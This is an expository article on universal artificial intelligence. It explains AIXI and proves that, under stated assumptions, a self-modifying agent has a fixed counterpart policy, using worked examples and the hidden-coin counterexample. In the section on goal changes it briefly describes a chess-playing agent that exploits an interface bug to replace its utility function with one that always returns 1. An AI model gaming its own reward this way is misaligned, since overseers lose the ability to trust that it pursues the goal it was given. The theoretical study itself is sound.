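# AIXI and Self-Modifying Agents: Can a Self-Modifying Agent Be Modelled Exactly by a Fixed One?

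## Agents, policies, AIXI and self-modification

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information from its surroundings and responds with actions. Universal artificial intelligence, a mathematical theory that Marcus Hutter began to develop around 2000, studies agents that could in principle cope with any surroundings a computer program could generate. Its central object is AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that always follows the same rule. A self-modifying agent, unlike AIXI, can take actions that change the program that will choose its later actions, or the goal that program pursues.

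Does the ability to rewrite itself make an agent a different kind of thing? Stated exactly, the question is whether a self-modifying agent has a fixed counterpart, an agent whose rule never changes and that takes the same actions in the world, with the same probabilities, whatever happens. A fixed rule can match the self-modifying agent even after that agent starts running new code, because the rule can depend on the entire past, including whatever led to the rewrite. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this observation into a theorem, assuming that a rewrite affects the agent's observations and utility only through what the agent then does. The theorem requires a few definitions and some care about what counts as a modification.

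### The agent and its environment

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, also from a finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, and is empty at the start. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, including histories the agent would never bring about. An agent following a single policy can therefore act one way on Monday and the opposite way on Tuesday, because its history has grown and the policy can prescribe different actions for different histories.

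The agent also has a belief $\rho$, which assigns probabilities to the next percept given the history and the action just taken. A belief and a policy together determine the probability of every history. The agent's utility function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Its objective is the discounted sum of these utilities over time, where utility at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. This sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept contains a reward and the utility of a history is its latest reward.

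Two quantities then measure how well a policy does from a given history $h$ onwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\big[\,u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\,\big], \qquad V^{\pi}(h) = Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h)).$$

$Q^{\pi}(ha)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(h)$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ immediately. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value at every history.

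A small case shows the machinery at work. An agent faces a lamp and two levers for two steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and gets utility 1 whenever the lamp lights. Lever A lights it half the time. Lever B is either sound, and then lights it always, or broken, and then never does; the agent gives "sound" a probability of 0.4. The calculation runs backwards from the second step. If the agent has pulled B and seen light, B is certainly sound, and a second pull is worth 1. If it has pulled B and seen nothing, B is broken, and A is worth 0.5. If it began with A it has learned nothing about B, so A, at 0.5, still beats B, at 0.4. Hence

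$$Q^{*}(A) = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95,$$
$$Q^{*}(B) = 0.4\,(1 + 0.9 \times 1) + 0.6\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0.5) = 1.03.$$

The optimal policy pulls B first, although A is more likely to light the lamp on that pull. It then stays with B if the lamp lights and switches to A if it doesn't.

### AIXI

In the lever example the belief came from two hypotheses, weighted 0.4 and 0.6. AIXI does the same with every environment that a program can describe. The version that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote on a single line covers an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, whose percepts consist of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. It is easier to read in two pieces. Write $e_i$ for the percept at step $i$, and $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ for the actions and percepts of a whole lifetime. The first piece gives a weight to each possible run of percepts:

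$$W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

$U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is a program which, when $U$ feeds it the agent's actions, prints out percepts. The sum collects all programs whose output agrees with the percepts in question and gives each the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Short programs count for more: one that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. The second piece picks the action at step $k$:

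$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\,\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\,\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\,\sum_{e_m}\;[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\;W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}).$$

The square bracket holds the reward still to come.

Everything to the left of the bracket is planning. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds, and the agent chooses again knowing the response, so the formula must alternate between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. In the lever example, strict alternation gives the correct value of 1.03. An agent that maximised once, choosing both pulls in advance, would do no better than pulling A twice, for a value of 0.95. An agent that averaged only after maximising, as if it knew from the start whether B is sound, would calculate a value of $0.4 \times 1.9 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 1.33$, which is more than any agent in its position can expect to get.

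A more general definition appears in Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*. An environment $\nu$ there is a function that gives the probability of a sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions, subject to the condition that no percept depends on later actions. The class $\mathcal{M}$ contains every such environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. (These "probabilities" may add up to less than one, because a program may at some point stop producing output.) AIXI's belief is the mixture

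$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}),$$

with a positive weight $w_\nu$ for every environment, and AIXI is a policy that is optimal for $\xi$. As the history grows, programs that conflict with it drop out of the calculation, just as "sound" drops out once lever B has left the lamp dark. That is all that learning amounts to in AIXI. The rule itself stays as it was.

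No computer can carry out this rule exactly. The next best thing would be an anytime algorithm, a program that gives a provisional answer, keeps revising it and eventually settles on the right one, though without any signal that it has settled. A function with such an algorithm is limit computable. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but he and Leike later found that the standard form, with an unlimited lifetime, is not. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. An algorithm that refines its estimates may then keep changing which action it ranks first forever, even though either would do. The other obstacle is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future assumes the interaction never ends. Leike and Hutter avoid both obstacles by defining value recursively, one step at a time, and by accepting an agent that falls short of the optimum by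 some small $\varepsilon$. That agent is limit computable. For finite lifetimes too, they prove limit computability only for the $\varepsilon$-optimal agent.

Writers often call AIXI a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the label applies because AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They mention the usual comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent that does not recognise that outside forces might alter its memory or computing device may take large risks with both.

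AIXI is called Cartesian for two different reasons. The first applies to any agent in the standard model. The agent sends actions and receives percepts, and nothing else connects the world to the agent's program. The second is specific to AIXI. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a forum post on giving AIXI a utility function in place of rewards, Heinisch traces the dualism to the fact that AIXI is incomputable but considers only computable environments, none of which can contain it. A computable agent could avoid this second problem but would still be Cartesian in the first sense.

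The shape of the loop also means that the definition of AIXI cannot express the question of whether AIXI would improve itself. Hutter nevertheless raised it, imagining a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, and answered "likely yes", reasoning that improvement raises reward. Making that answer precise requires adding something to the model, and what to add depends on which change is being considered.

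### Memory, policy, program text and goal

People use "self-modification" for at least four kinds of change, of which a change of memory is the mildest. AIXI keeps a perfect record of its interactions, and the growth of this record only gives the policy a longer input. But Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that a real-world agent's memory is part of the environment, which can therefore alter it. If a fault erases part of the record, the policy receives a history that never took place. The model then fails to describe the agent's situation, but the policy is still the same function from histories to actions.

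Learning is where confusion most easily sets in. Q-learning, a standard algorithm of reinforcement learning, keeps a table $T$ with an entry for every pair of a state and an action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it adjusts one entry by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$T(s,a) \leftarrow T(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} T(s',a') - T(s,a)\,\big].$$

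In its simplest form, the agent then takes the action with the highest entry in the table for the current state. This mapping from states to actions, usually called a "policy" in reinforcement learning, changes as the table changes, so the agent seems to switch policies constantly.

Suppose such a learner faces the two levers. There is only one state, and for simplicity the update leaves out future reward and uses $\alpha = 0.5$. The table starts at 0.5 for lever A and 0.6 for lever B, so the learner pulls B. If the lamp stays dark, the entry for B falls to 0.3 and the learner chooses A next. If the lamp lights, the entry rises to 0.8 and the learner stays with B. The state-to-action map changes in the first case but not in the second. In both cases, though, anyone who knows the starting table, the update rule and the history can work out the next action. The function from histories to actions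 (B first, then B after a light or A after darkness) is the same as it was before the first pull. Everitt and colleagues point out that neither Q-learning nor the related algorithm SARSA modifies its policy in their sense, although the state-to-action map evolves. If the learner sometimes explores at random, the same holds for a function that returns probabilities.

One could object that this argument proves too much, because it also applies to a program that overwrites its own source code. Such a program is also just a starting state and a set of instructions, so anyone who knows both should be able to recompute what it will do from the history. This is a good objection, and it is close to the theorem about fixed counterparts. The difference lies in how the formal model describes the agent. A change of policy occurs when the current action selects, from a set of alternatives, the function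 that picks the next action, whereas the Q-learner only ever selects a lever.

The text of a program can also change while the policy stays the same, because many programs compute the same function. An agent that replaces a slow routine with a faster one that gives identical answers has changed its code but not its policy. Everitt and colleagues consider such rewrites beneficial because they save computing time and leave behaviour essentially unchanged. These rewrites make no difference in a theory that ignores computing time, but may be the main reason to self-modify when time is limited. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the classic design of an agent with full access to its own code. It may rewrite any part of its program, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Such a rewrite can change the text alone or the policy as well, and the two kinds of change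 should have separate names even when one edit makes both.

The goal itself can change too. In the standard illustration, from the same paper, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface, and its utility is the reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, the agent assigns every future the same perfect utility, however the chess goes. Heinisch lists two other ways the utility function can change besides cheating. An accident may damage the part of memory that stores it, or programmers may overwrite it to correct a mistake of their own.

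### A model in which actions choose policies

To make a change of policy part of the theory, Everitt and colleagues split every action in two. One component is the world action $\check a_t$, the part that affects the environment. The other is a name $p_{t+1}$ from a set of names $\mathcal{P}$, and a function $\iota$ assigns a policy to every name. If names are strings of bits, $\iota$ can be a program interpreter. So

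$$a_t = (\check a_t,\, p_{t+1}), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \iota(p_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} = \pi_{t+1}(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t).$$

The initial policy $\pi_1$ picks only the first action. That action names the successor $\pi_2$, which picks the second action, which names $\pi_3$, and so on. A policy that always names itself is non-modifying. If the set contains only one name, the model reduces to the ordinary agent.

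In the lever example, let "start" stand for a policy that pulls B and names "react" as its successor. Let "react" stand for a policy that pulls B after a light and A after darkness, and names itself as its successor. An agent that begins with "start" has swapped its program after one step. It names its successor before it sees whether the lamp lights, so the successor's own rule must already include the right response to either outcome. Someone who watched only the levers and the lamp would see exactly the same behaviour as the Q-learner's.

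The model lets the agent adopt any policy that has a name, at any step, and assumes the agent knows which policy each name stands for. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates what real agents could do. They chose it because they wanted to find agents that would refrain from harmful rewrites, and an agent that refrains with every option open will also refrain with fewer. But the model allows only the agent to change its program, so nobody else can restore the old one.

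The action contains a name for the new policy, rather than the policy itself, to avoid a contradiction. A policy is a function of histories, and histories now include the agent's past choices of policy. If actions could contain any policy, the set of policies $\Pi$ would need at least $2^{|\Pi|}$ members, which is impossible because $2^{|\Pi|} > |\Pi|$ by Cantor's theorem.

We can also derive the contradiction by constructing a policy that has no name. Suppose that every policy has a name. For each name $p$, let $h_p$ be the one-step history in which the agent pulls lever A, names $p$ and sees the lamp light. Define a policy $\delta$ that, on each $h_p$, takes a different action from the one the policy named $p$ would take. For every name $p$, $\delta$ differs from the policy named $p$ on $h_p$, so $\delta$ has no name. The same construction works for any set of names.

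If policies are named by programs, most policies have no name, because there are uncountably many policies but only countably many programs. An agent that picks its successors from ordinary programs can't adopt a policy that no program computes. AIXI's policy is one of these, so such an agent could never turn itself into AIXI.

An agent cannot choose a policy that has no name, and the best policy might be one of these. Everitt and colleagues therefore take a policy over world actions alone that is optimal in the ordinary sense, add a new name $p^*$, and define the policy called $p^*$ to perform those world actions and always name itself. The new name is also a new possible action, which changes what the policies are defined over, but they prove that $p^*$ remains optimal in the enlarged model. Fixed counterparts exist even if some policies have no name, because a fixed counterpart is a policy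 over world actions only and no agent has to select it.

The model of utility modification has the same structure, with a utility function in place of the name. Each action is a pair $(\check a_t, u_{t+1})$, and the agent's next choice is whichever action is best according to $u_{t+1}$. The agent can now adopt only policies that are optimal for some utility function, but this restricts it very little. For any policy over world actions, there is a utility function that equals 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, and pursuing that utility function means following that policy. The problem about size does not return, because utility functions here take only world actions and percepts as inputs and so never refer to one another. The two models differ in how the agent evaluates plans. An agent that can change its goal might judge a plan by its current goal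 or by the one it will have later, and the chess player's trick is worthwhile only if the agent judges by the later one.

### Whether the successor is the same agent

Speaking of an agent and its successor seems to presuppose that the agent survives rewriting itself. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that when self-modification is thoroughgoing, whether the agent survives is not a fact about the system alone. He holds that some part must stay unmodified while anything else is modified, and he calls this part the "supplement", a term from Jacques Derrida. A problem arises when a system can also alter the tests that it, or anyone else, would use to recognise its later states as its own.

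The formal version represents a system by three operators on a space of states: an update, a discrimination operator that tells features apart, and a self-representation. Identity is unconditional if all three preserve the same non-trivial division of the state space. Perrier's main theorem concerns systems whose self-representation is built from the discrimination tests. If the order of updating and testing affects the result, so does the order of updating and self-representation, unless the terms happen to cancel. He concludes that the identity of such a system is relative to a frame, meaning a decision about which structures to treat as fixed.

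The theorem supports only a weaker conclusion. If a system's states fall into two blocks that none of the three operators ever mixes, the division between the blocks stays undisturbed, even if updating and testing conflict badly inside one of them. Perrier acknowledges that his algebra only restricts where unconditional identity can occur and does not rule it out. Frame-relativity is a plausible expectation for systems that can rewrite their own tests, but it has not been proved for all of them.

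Whether a self-modifying agent has a fixed counterpart doesn't depend on whether the agent survives being rewritten. The model of Everitt and colleagues has one stream of world actions and one stream of percepts, and it defines the successor as whatever program picks the next action. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every history of world actions and percepts. Someone who thinks the original agent perished at the first rewrite will therefore compute the same probabilities as someone who thinks it lived on. They would have more to disagree about if the agent could copy itself or merge with another, because several streams could then count as continuing the first one, but the model allows only one.

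## Why every self-modifying agent has a fixed counterpart

A fixed agent could match a self-modifying agent exactly in behaviour, in value (expected discounted utility), or in the time and memory it needs to choose its actions. When utility depends only on world actions and percepts, agents that match in behaviour also match in value. The reverse does not hold, because very different courses of action can have the same value. Everitt and colleagues prove results only about behaviour and value. A fixed agent that matches in both may still need far more time or memory than the self-modifying agent it imitates.

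### Treating the program as data

The proof uses an idea familiar from ordinary computers. A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. When a program overwrites part of itself, the processor continues the same cycle with the new instructions. An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, can work the same way. Suppose an interpreter stores the text of an agent's current program. At every step it runs that program on the history, outputs the resulting world action, and replaces the stored text with that of the successor the program has named. The interpreter then takes exactly the same actions as the self-modifying agent, although its own code never changes.

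Versions of this argument are half a century older than AIXI. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote that there was much evidence that the nervous system is strictly determinate and also that it reorganises itself, which some people thought impossible. According to Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Ashby's answer was that a system's organisation can appear to change if some of its variables are step functions of the others, meaning they stay constant for a while and then jump. For example, a heating system might switch to a summer schedule on the first hot day. One rule that includes the switch describes the system all year, but anyone who leaves the switch out will conclude that the rule has changed.

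Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, applied the argument to learning machines. He imagined a reader asking how a machine's rules could change if they should already describe how it will react whatever its history. He agreed that the rules in this sense are "quite time-invariant". The rules that change during learning are more limited, "claiming only an ephemeral validity".

One of the designs he sketched in the same pages shows both kinds of rule. The machine stores propositions, some of which are imperatives, and is built to carry out any imperative it has classed as well established. If a teacher tells it to do its homework, and it has already accepted that whatever the teacher says is true, it can derive the imperative to do the homework, and it starts work. It may also arrive at imperatives through induction, such as not using a slow method when a quicker one is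 available. The set of imperatives changes throughout the machine's education, but the rule that it carries out well-established ones is built in and does not change.

In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) denied that any system can change its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that takes present states into future states. As Shalizi summarises the argument, if the rule seems to vary with the system's state, the observer has misdescribed it, and the actual rule is unchanging. If the rule varies with an outside input, the system is not reorganising itself. If we count the source of that input as part of the system, the larger system again has one unchanging rule. This last step is valid, but the larger system's rule may depend on things the original system could not observe.

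*On Self-Modifying Programs* (Reiter, 1972) gives an early proof of this kind of equivalence. Reiter took it for granted that self-modification cannot enlarge the class of computable functions, and asked whether it adds anything to a much weaker class of programs called Ianov schemata, which are finite flowcharts whose operations and tests have no particular meaning. To these he added instructions that overwrite other instructions or redirect jumps. In one example, a loop performs an operation A and then a test p. If p fails on the first pass, the program overwrites the instruction that performs A, so the second pass skips it. If p succeeds, the second pass performs A again.

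An ordinary flowchart can do the same by keeping two copies of that part of the loop, one with A and one without, and sending control to the right copy after the test. Reiter's algorithm applies this method throughout the program. Here, the state of a self-modifying program means the current contents of its modifiable instructions together with the current targets of its movable jumps. There are only finitely many such states, so the algorithm can make a copy of each instruction for every state in which control might reach it. It then fills in each copy with the instruction as it would be in that state and deletes the steps that only modify the program. The result is a fixed flowchart that performs the same operations and tests in the same order. Reiter's comparison of the two programs ignores the modification steps, just as behavioural equivalence ignores the names of successors.

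### Recovering the program from the history

The interpreter argument shows that the machine as a whole follows a fixed rule. But a policy over world actions receives only a list of world actions and percepts, with no record of which programs were running. A fixed counterpart therefore exists only if the current program can be worked out from that list.

Write $h$ for a full history, which includes the names of successors, and $\check h$ for the same history with the names removed. The initial policy $\pi_1$ and the naming function $\iota$ are both given. The names can then be filled in from the beginning:

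1. Apply $\pi_1$ to the empty history. The result is a world action $\check a_1$ and a name $p_2$.
2. Add the first percept $e_1$ from the record. Look up $\pi_2 = \iota(p_2)$ and apply it to the history so far, which gives $\check a_2$ and $p_3$.
3. Continue in this way up to step $t$. The fixed counterpart takes the world action that $\pi_t$ produces.

At each stage the calculated world action should agree with the one in the record. If it doesn't, the self-modifying agent could never have produced this record, and it makes no difference what the counterpart does there. If all the actions agree, only one sequence of names fits, since every policy involved is deterministic. Everitt and colleagues define the fixed counterpart, which they call the associated world policy $\check\pi$, by

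$$\check\pi(\check h_{<t}) = \text{the world action chosen by } \pi_t(h_{<t}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the one full history that has positive probability and becomes $\check h_{<t}$ when the names are removed.

To prove that the two agents are behaviourally equivalent, we calculate the probability of a history for each. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be 1 if $\pi$ chooses $a$ after $h$, and 0 otherwise. The probability that the self-modifying agent produces a particular full history is a product with two factors for each step, one for the action and one for the percept:

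$$P_{\text{self}}(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k<t} \pi_k(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\rho(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The probability of the corresponding world history is the sum of these products over all possible sequences of names. Modification independence now comes in. It implies that $\rho(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$ is the same whatever the names are, so the percept factors can be taken outside the sum:

$$P_{\text{self}}(\check h_{<t}) = \Big[\prod_{k<t}\rho(e_k \mid \check h_{<k}\check a_k)\Big]\;\sum_{p_2,\dots,p_t}\;\prod_{k<t}\pi_k\big((\check a_k,p_{k+1}) \mid h_{<k}\big).$$

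If the self-modifying agent would have taken the recorded actions after the recorded percepts, exactly one sequence of names contributes 1 to the sum, and all the others contribute 0. If it would not, the whole sum is 0. The product $\prod_{k<t} \check\pi(\check a_k \mid \check h_{<k})$ has the same value in both cases. In particular, it is 0 for a record that the self-modifying agent could not have produced, because the counterpart also chooses differently at the first point where the record departs from what the agent would do. Its arbitrary choices after that point therefore never matter. Replacing the sum with this product gives

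$$P_{\text{self}}(\check h_{<t}) = \prod_{k<t}\check\pi(\check a_k \mid \check h_{<k})\;\rho(e_k \mid \check h_{<k}\check a_k) = P_{\text{fixed}}(\check h_{<t}).$$

The two agents have equal value because the initial utility function $u_1$ depends only on the world history, and each world history has the same probability for both agents. The expected discounted sum of $u_1$ is therefore the same. The argument also works for an agent that changes its utility function, provided that each utility function determines which action the agent will take, including how it breaks ties. But both agents must then be judged by the same utility function. If one were judged by $u_1$ and the other by a function it adopted later, their values could differ even though they behaved identically.

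### Two programs and their fixed counterpart

Take an agent with two world actions, L and R, that receives a percept of 0 or 1 after each action. The percepts are fair coin tosses, whatever the agent does. The agent starts with program A, which always plays L. As long as A has seen no 1 it also names itself as successor, but once it has seen a 1 it names B. Program B plays R and names itself forever. A typical run looks like this:

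| Step | Program running | World action | Successor named | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | L | A | 0 |
| 2 | A | L | A | 1 |
| 3 | A | L | B | 0 |
| 4 | B | R | B | 1 |
| 5 | B | R | B | 0 |

The 1 arrives at the end of step 2, so A cannot respond to it until step 3, and B does not act until step 4. In general, the agent plays R at step $t$ exactly when a 1 has occurred by step $t-2$. This rule completely describes the fixed counterpart without referring to A or B.

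Suppose each R earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 1/2. The value of the self-modifying agent can be found by following the programs. B earns 1 at every step, so its value from the moment it takes over is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. An agent still running A that has just seen a 1 earns nothing now and starts running B at the next step, which makes its position worth $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$. Let $V$ be the value of running A before any 1 has appeared. The agent earns nothing at the current step, and the next percept is equally likely to leave it where it was or to put it in the position worth 1. So

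$$V = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 V + \tfrac12 \times 1\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \tfrac13.$$

For the fixed counterpart we can forget about programs and add up the chances of playing R. At step $t \geq 3$ it plays R unless the first $t-2$ percepts were all 0, so its value is

$$\sum_{t=3}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{t-1}\left[1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{t-2}\right] = \tfrac12 - \tfrac16 = \tfrac13.$$

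Equal value alone would have been much weaker evidence that the two agents are alike. A policy that ignores its percepts and plays R at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on also has value $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots = \tfrac13$. But it always plays R at step 3, whereas the agent that starts with A does so only half the time.

### What the proof assumes

The reconstruction works only if the agent's own history determines which program runs next. This holds when the current program produces each action, each action determines the next program, and every name keeps its meaning. The condition fails if an outsider swaps the program or edits the interpreter so that "B" stands for something new. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases from their model. Whether an overwritten agent has a fixed counterpart depends on what we count as the environment.

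The proof also assumes modification independence for both percepts and utility. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption about percepts as mainly technical, and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, so that percepts cannot depend on how the agent has changed inside. It fails if other agents can read the program and respond to it. The assumption about utility fails if, for instance, a designer penalises rewriting. If the designer gives the agent in the example a utility of 1 for each R only while its original program is in place, the self-modifying agent's value drops to 0, because it never plays R before installing B. The fixed counterpart plays the same moves without ever replacing its program, so its value is still 1/3.

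A third assumption is that the counterpart can consult the whole history. If each program can remember only the latest percept, program A can still install B on seeing a 1, and B will go on playing R after the 1 has gone from memory. The fact that B is running records that a 1 occurred. A fixed policy with the same one-percept memory has no such record, so it cannot act in the same way. Orseau and Ring show that if the environment can also alter the memory, only truly random behaviour can be optimal in some environments.

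Reiter's flowcharts have a similar limit when programs can grow. He considered a program that repeats a test q and adds another copy of the operation A to itself each time q succeeds. When q fails, the program performs A once more than the number of successes and then halts. No fixed flowchart of his kind can imitate this program, because the number of successes has no upper limit and a finite flowchart can keep track of only finitely many cases. The program has a fixed counterpart in the model of Everitt and colleagues, because a policy that reads the full history can count the successes.

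The last assumption is unlimited computing power. The model treats policies as functions and ignores the time needed to compute them. An actual machine that reconstructed the names from the beginning at every step would have to rerun all the earlier programs before it could act, although an interpreter that stores the current program can avoid most of that work. The fixed counterpart is still computable if every program the agent might install is computable and always produces an answer, because the interpreter is then an ordinary program too.

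### Random modifications

So far every program has been deterministic, and the proof relied on this to fill in the names. A program might instead choose its successor at random, or try to install a successor and sometimes fail. The world history then determines only how likely each program is to be running, but that is enough to define a fixed counterpart.

Let $w(p_{2:t} \mid \check h_{<t})$ be the probability that the agent's successors so far have been $p_2,\dots,p_t$, given the world history. The fixed counterpart takes each world action with its average probability over these possibilities:

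$$\check\pi(\check a \mid \check h_{<t}) = \sum_{p_{2:t}} w(p_{2:t} \mid \check h_{<t})\;\pi_t(\check a \mid h_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_t(\check a \mid h_{<t})$ is the probability that the program at step $t$ takes world action $\check a$, whatever successor it names. After each step the weights need updating, because the action just taken is evidence about which program took it. The new weight of a sequence is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the latest action and successor:

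$$w(p_{2:t+1} \mid \check h_{<t}\check a_t e_t) \;\propto\; w(p_{2:t} \mid \check h_{<t})\;\pi_t\big((\check a_t,p_{t+1}) \mid h_{<t}\big).$$

The percept $e_t$ does not appear on the right-hand side because, under modification independence, its probability is the same whichever program is running. That probability therefore cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose an agent tosses an internal coin and installs program C or program D with equal probability. C plays R 90% of the time, D plays R 20% of the time, and neither ever replaces itself. On the first move after the installation, the counterpart plays R with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. If that move was R, the probability that C was installed rises to $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$, so the counterpart plays R again with probability $0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.77$. The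 chance of two Rs in a row is therefore $0.55 \times 0.77 \approx 0.425$. The self-modifying agent plays two Rs with the same probability, $0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.425$. A policy that played R with probability 0.55 on every move would match the agent on the first move, but it would produce two Rs only about 30% of the time.

The proof of equivalence is nearly the same as before. By definition, the counterpart takes each action after a given world history with the same probability as the self-modifying agent. The percept probabilities are also the same for both agents, so multiplying these action and percept probabilities gives every world history the same probability under both. Everitt and colleagues prove the result only for deterministic policies, but their proof already sums over possible successors. With random policies, more than one term in that sum can be positive.

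This argument assumes that the coin inside the agent is independent of the environment. If the same coin also affects the environment, averaging is no longer enough.

### When one hidden coin changes both the agent and the world

Suppose an agent chooses once between L and R. Before the choice, someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. On heads, a mechanism overwrites the agent's program with "play L", and L becomes the winning move. On tails, the mechanism installs "play R", and R becomes the winning move. After the choice, the agent receives a percept of 1 if it won and 0 if it lost.

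The rewritten agent always wins. To match it, a fixed policy would have to play L on heads and R on tails, but its history is the same in both cases. All it can do is play L with some probability $q$. It then wins with probability $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is. The averaging method from the random case sets $q = \tfrac12$, and the two agents then compare as follows:

| Outcome | Rewritten agent | Fixed policy with $q = \tfrac12$ |
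|---|---|---|
| L and win | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| L and lose | 0 | 1/4 |
| R and win | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| R and lose | 0 | 1/4 |

Both agents play L half the time, so their moves alone don't distinguish them. They differ in how their moves correlate with the results. The proof fails where it takes the percept factors outside the sum over names, because that step requires a percept to have the same probability whichever program is running. Here the program gives information about how the coin fell. Someone who knew only that the agent was about to play L would give it an even chance of winning, but someone who also knew that the mechanism had just installed "play L" would be certain that it would win. The program and the result are correlated because both depend on the coin, not because the program affects the result.

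A fixed counterpart is impossible here only because the coin affects both the program and the reward but does not appear in the agent's history. If the coin rewrote the program but had no effect on the winning move, this would be an ordinary random modification, and averaging would work. If it set the winning move but left the program alone, every agent would face the same uncertainty. If the agent could see the coin, a fixed policy could play L on heads and R on tails.

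When the game is repeated, the gap depends on what the agent can learn from its results. With a reward of 1 for each win and a discount factor of 1/2, the rewritten agent is worth 2. If one toss settles the winning move for all rounds, a fixed policy has an even chance in the first round and can infer the winning move from the result, so it is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 1.5$. If there is a new toss and a new rewrite before every round, earlier results don't help, and no fixed policy is worth more than 1.

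Following Ashby, one could treat the coin as part of the system, since the agent and the coin together have an unchanging rule. But this rule takes the coin as an input, so it is not a policy over the agent's history, and a fixed agent could follow it only with a sensor pointed at the coin. By changing the agent's program, the mechanism has in effect given the agent information it never received as a percept.

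The coin example may seem contrived, and the agent in it does not really modify itself, since an outside mechanism makes the change. Everitt and colleagues mention a less artificial case, in which a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. They count this as a kind of self-modification because the rover's own action led to it. What the damaged computer does next will depend partly on the rock. If the rock also affects the route ahead in ways the rover's sensors have not detected, it plays the same role as the coin.

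### Whether the result is trivial

Some readers will feel that the theorem achieves very little, because it keeps the agent's program fixed only by relabelling what we used to call the program as memory, and anything could be made to look constant that way. They are partly right. The proof is short, the interpreter argument was in print in 1950, and Everitt and colleagues treat the result as a lemma in an appendix.

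The theorem does more than relabel the agent's program as memory. It shows that, under its assumptions, the current program contains no information about the world beyond what is already in the history. Whether this is true depends on how the agent is connected to its surroundings, and it is false in the hidden-coin example. Even if we call the rewritten agent's program memory there, no policy over the agent's history wins more than half the time.

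Under the theorem's assumptions, no self-modifying agent can have a higher expected reward than the best fixed policy, because each one has exactly the same expected reward as its fixed counterpart. AIXI is by definition an optimal fixed policy when its own mixture of environments supplies the probabilities. So if rewriting affects percepts and rewards only through world actions, no self-modifying agent can have a higher expected reward than AIXI by those same probabilities. Someone who thinks AIXI is at a disadvantage because it cannot change its program therefore has to say which assumption fails, for example that other agents can read the program or that computing time is short.

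Everitt and colleagues needed the lemma to show that self-modifying agents have optimal policies. There may be infinitely many names for successors, and so infinitely many actions, and an infinite set of actions need not contain a best one. For example, if the actions are worth 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on towards 1, each is worse than the next. But there are only finitely many world actions, and an optimal policy over them exists. By the lemma, the self-naming policy $p^*$ built from that policy is also optimal among self-modifying agents. Reiter's equivalence is useful in a similar way. An algorithm can decide whether an Ianov schema halts and whether two of them are equivalent. Reiter's construction turns any of his self-modifying programs into an ordinary schema, so an algorithm can decide the same questions for those programs.

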